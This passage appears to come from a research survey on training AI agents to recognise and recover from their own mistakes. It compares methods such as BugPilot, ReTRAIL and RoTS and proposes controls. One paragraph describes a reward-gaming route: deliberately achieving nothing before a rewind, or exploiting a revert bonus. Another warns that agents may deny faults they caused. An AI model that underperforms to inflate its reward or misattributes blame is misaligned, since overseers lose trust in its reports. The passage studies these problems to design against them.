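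Two other methods use a stronger model as a teacher. In *ReTerm* (2026), the teacher takes over a command-line task after the student has failed and continues from the student's own history. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's recovery. The damage comes from the student's real mistakes, but the student is prompted to recover, so it doesn't have to discover that anything is wrong. In *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), the teacher reviews a few of the student's steps at a time. If they make no progress, the program returns to the earlier state and the teacher supplies a better action from there. This teaches the student to avoid the mistake but doesn't teach it to recognise one it has already made.

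*Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains agents to reflect on faults that come from tools and users. This should make them more robust, but an agent trained only on faults caused by others might learn to suspect its tools first, a habit that leads agents to deny causing faults that they did cause.

For coding agents, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, collected bugs that an agent had caused by accident. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing projects and kept the cases where its changes broke a test. For comparison, they also asked it to introduce bugs on purpose. The accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average and the deliberate ones 1.3. Claude then repaired bugs of both kinds, and the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on its successful repairs, after a first round of training on other bugs:

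| Second round of training | SWE-bench Verified problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| More bugs from two older collections | 50.5% and 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

The 2-point gain is about ten problems out of 500. The same training on accidental bugs lowered a smaller model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%, so the evidence that this training helps is weak.

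*BugPilot* also did not train any model on its own mistakes. Claude caused the bugs, and Qwen, the student model, learned from the repairs. The researchers leave bugs made by the student to future work. Each repair began in a new conversation with a bug report but no record of the edits that had caused the bug. Claude repaired 41.4% of the bugs it had accidentally caused, and GPT-5 repaired 53.4% of them, a gap of 12.0 points. On SWE-smith, an older collection of bugs, the gap was 11.6 points. Claude's own bugs therefore do not seem to have been especially hard for it to repair, at least when a report described them and nothing connected them with its earlier work.

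### Training with a rewind action

The newest methods let the agent restore an earlier state during training. When the agent rewinds in ReTRAIL, a method by Ye and colleagues, the environment returns to the chosen state, the abandoned steps disappear from the record, and the agent keeps a short note on what it learned from them. Ye and colleagues tested ReTRAIL on two puzzle games, Minesweeper and Sokoban, and on one simulation of household tasks and one of science experiments.

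The rewind action by itself was no help. An untrained model with a plain prompt did slightly worse on all four tasks when it could rewind. ReTRAIL therefore trains the actions and the notes separately. It compares different continuations from the same restored state, and makes the more successful actions more likely. For each note, the reward is:

reward = progress after rewinding − progress on the abandoned path

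If the agent completed one subgoal before it rewound and three afterwards, the reward for the note is 3 − 1 = 2. ReTRAIL applies this reward only to the text of the note, and rewards the actions on the abandoned path only for the progress they made before the rewind. Otherwise, the agent could gain by deliberately achieving nothing on that path, which would raise the reward to 3. A bonus for reverting is open to the same abuse.

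On Minesweeper, the trained agent succeeded in 58.8% of games without rewinding, 63.5% with it, and 95.3% when it could make up to three attempts guided by its notes. The best earlier method reached 70.8% under the same rules. Retrying alone could explain much of the last and largest gain. Three independent attempts, each with a 63.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.365³ ≈ 95.1% of games. The real figure for retrying alone would be lower, because a game that is hard on the first attempt is still hard on the next, and all three attempts shared a limit of 60 calls to the model. Only an experiment without the notes can show how much lower.

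Agents can get some of the benefit of rewinding without training. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, left the model unchanged and had a separate reviewer decide when to go back, which raised average success by up to 6.57 points.

### Recognition or a habit of retrying

An agent's getting better at recovering from its mistakes does not prove that it has got better at recognizing them, and one benchmark measures the two separately. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They replayed real failed runs up to a mistake, or up to five steps past it, then had another agent take over, with the earlier steps presented as its own. A model then judged from the second agent's output whether that agent had noticed the mistake.

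| Agent | Success right after the mistake | Success five steps later | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 25.9% | 50.3% |

The first two agents recovered about equally often right after the mistake, although one noticed it almost twice as often. Part of the difference in noticing may come from how much each agent writes down, since the judge could count only what the agents wrote.

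Bu and colleagues also trained agents on recoveries. Their method, RoTS, finds the errors in an agent's failed attempts by comparing those attempts with neighbouring ones, then gives a model advice on how to recover and has it continue from the error. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 43.5% of cases right after a mistake and 26.7% five steps later, compared with 40.7% and 19.0% for OpenCUA-7B, an agent of the same size. The larger lead after five steps suggests that the training helped most with mistakes that had already had consequences, which are harder to trace.

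For each method, a specific control would show whether the training taught recognition:

| Training | Control | Result if the agent learned recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final result | Start from the same broken state with two different records of how it arose | The agent's diagnosis follows the record |
| SCoRe | Hide the first answer and ask for another | Fewer second answers are correct |
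| Backtracking symbol | Drop the same number of candidates at random | Accuracy falls |
| Agent-R | Cut the failed attempts at a random step | The benefit shrinks |
| *BugPilot* | Train the student on its own bugs, with and without the record of its edits | It repairs more bugs with the record |
| ReTRAIL | Replace the notes with neutral text of the same length | Success falls |
| RoTS | Leave the recoveries out of the training data | The agent notices fewer mistakes |

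Passing these controls would show that an agent can find a mistake, but not that it can tell its own mistakes from other faults. In Minesweeper, Sokoban and arithmetic, nobody else acts and the starting position is sound, so the agent causes every setback. An agent that always blamed itself would be right every time, and the training would give it no reason to consider other causes. In a shared project, the same habit would lead it to accept blame for faults it didn't cause.

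Training for self-attribution therefore needs failures that look alike but have different causes. In the scheduler example, developers could produce the same missing-key error through the agent's own rename, an older fault or a colleague's edit. If the three causes were equally common, an agent that always gave the same answer would be right only a third of the time. Developers could then base the reward on both the repair and whether the agent named the right cause, which they could establish by rerunning the test.
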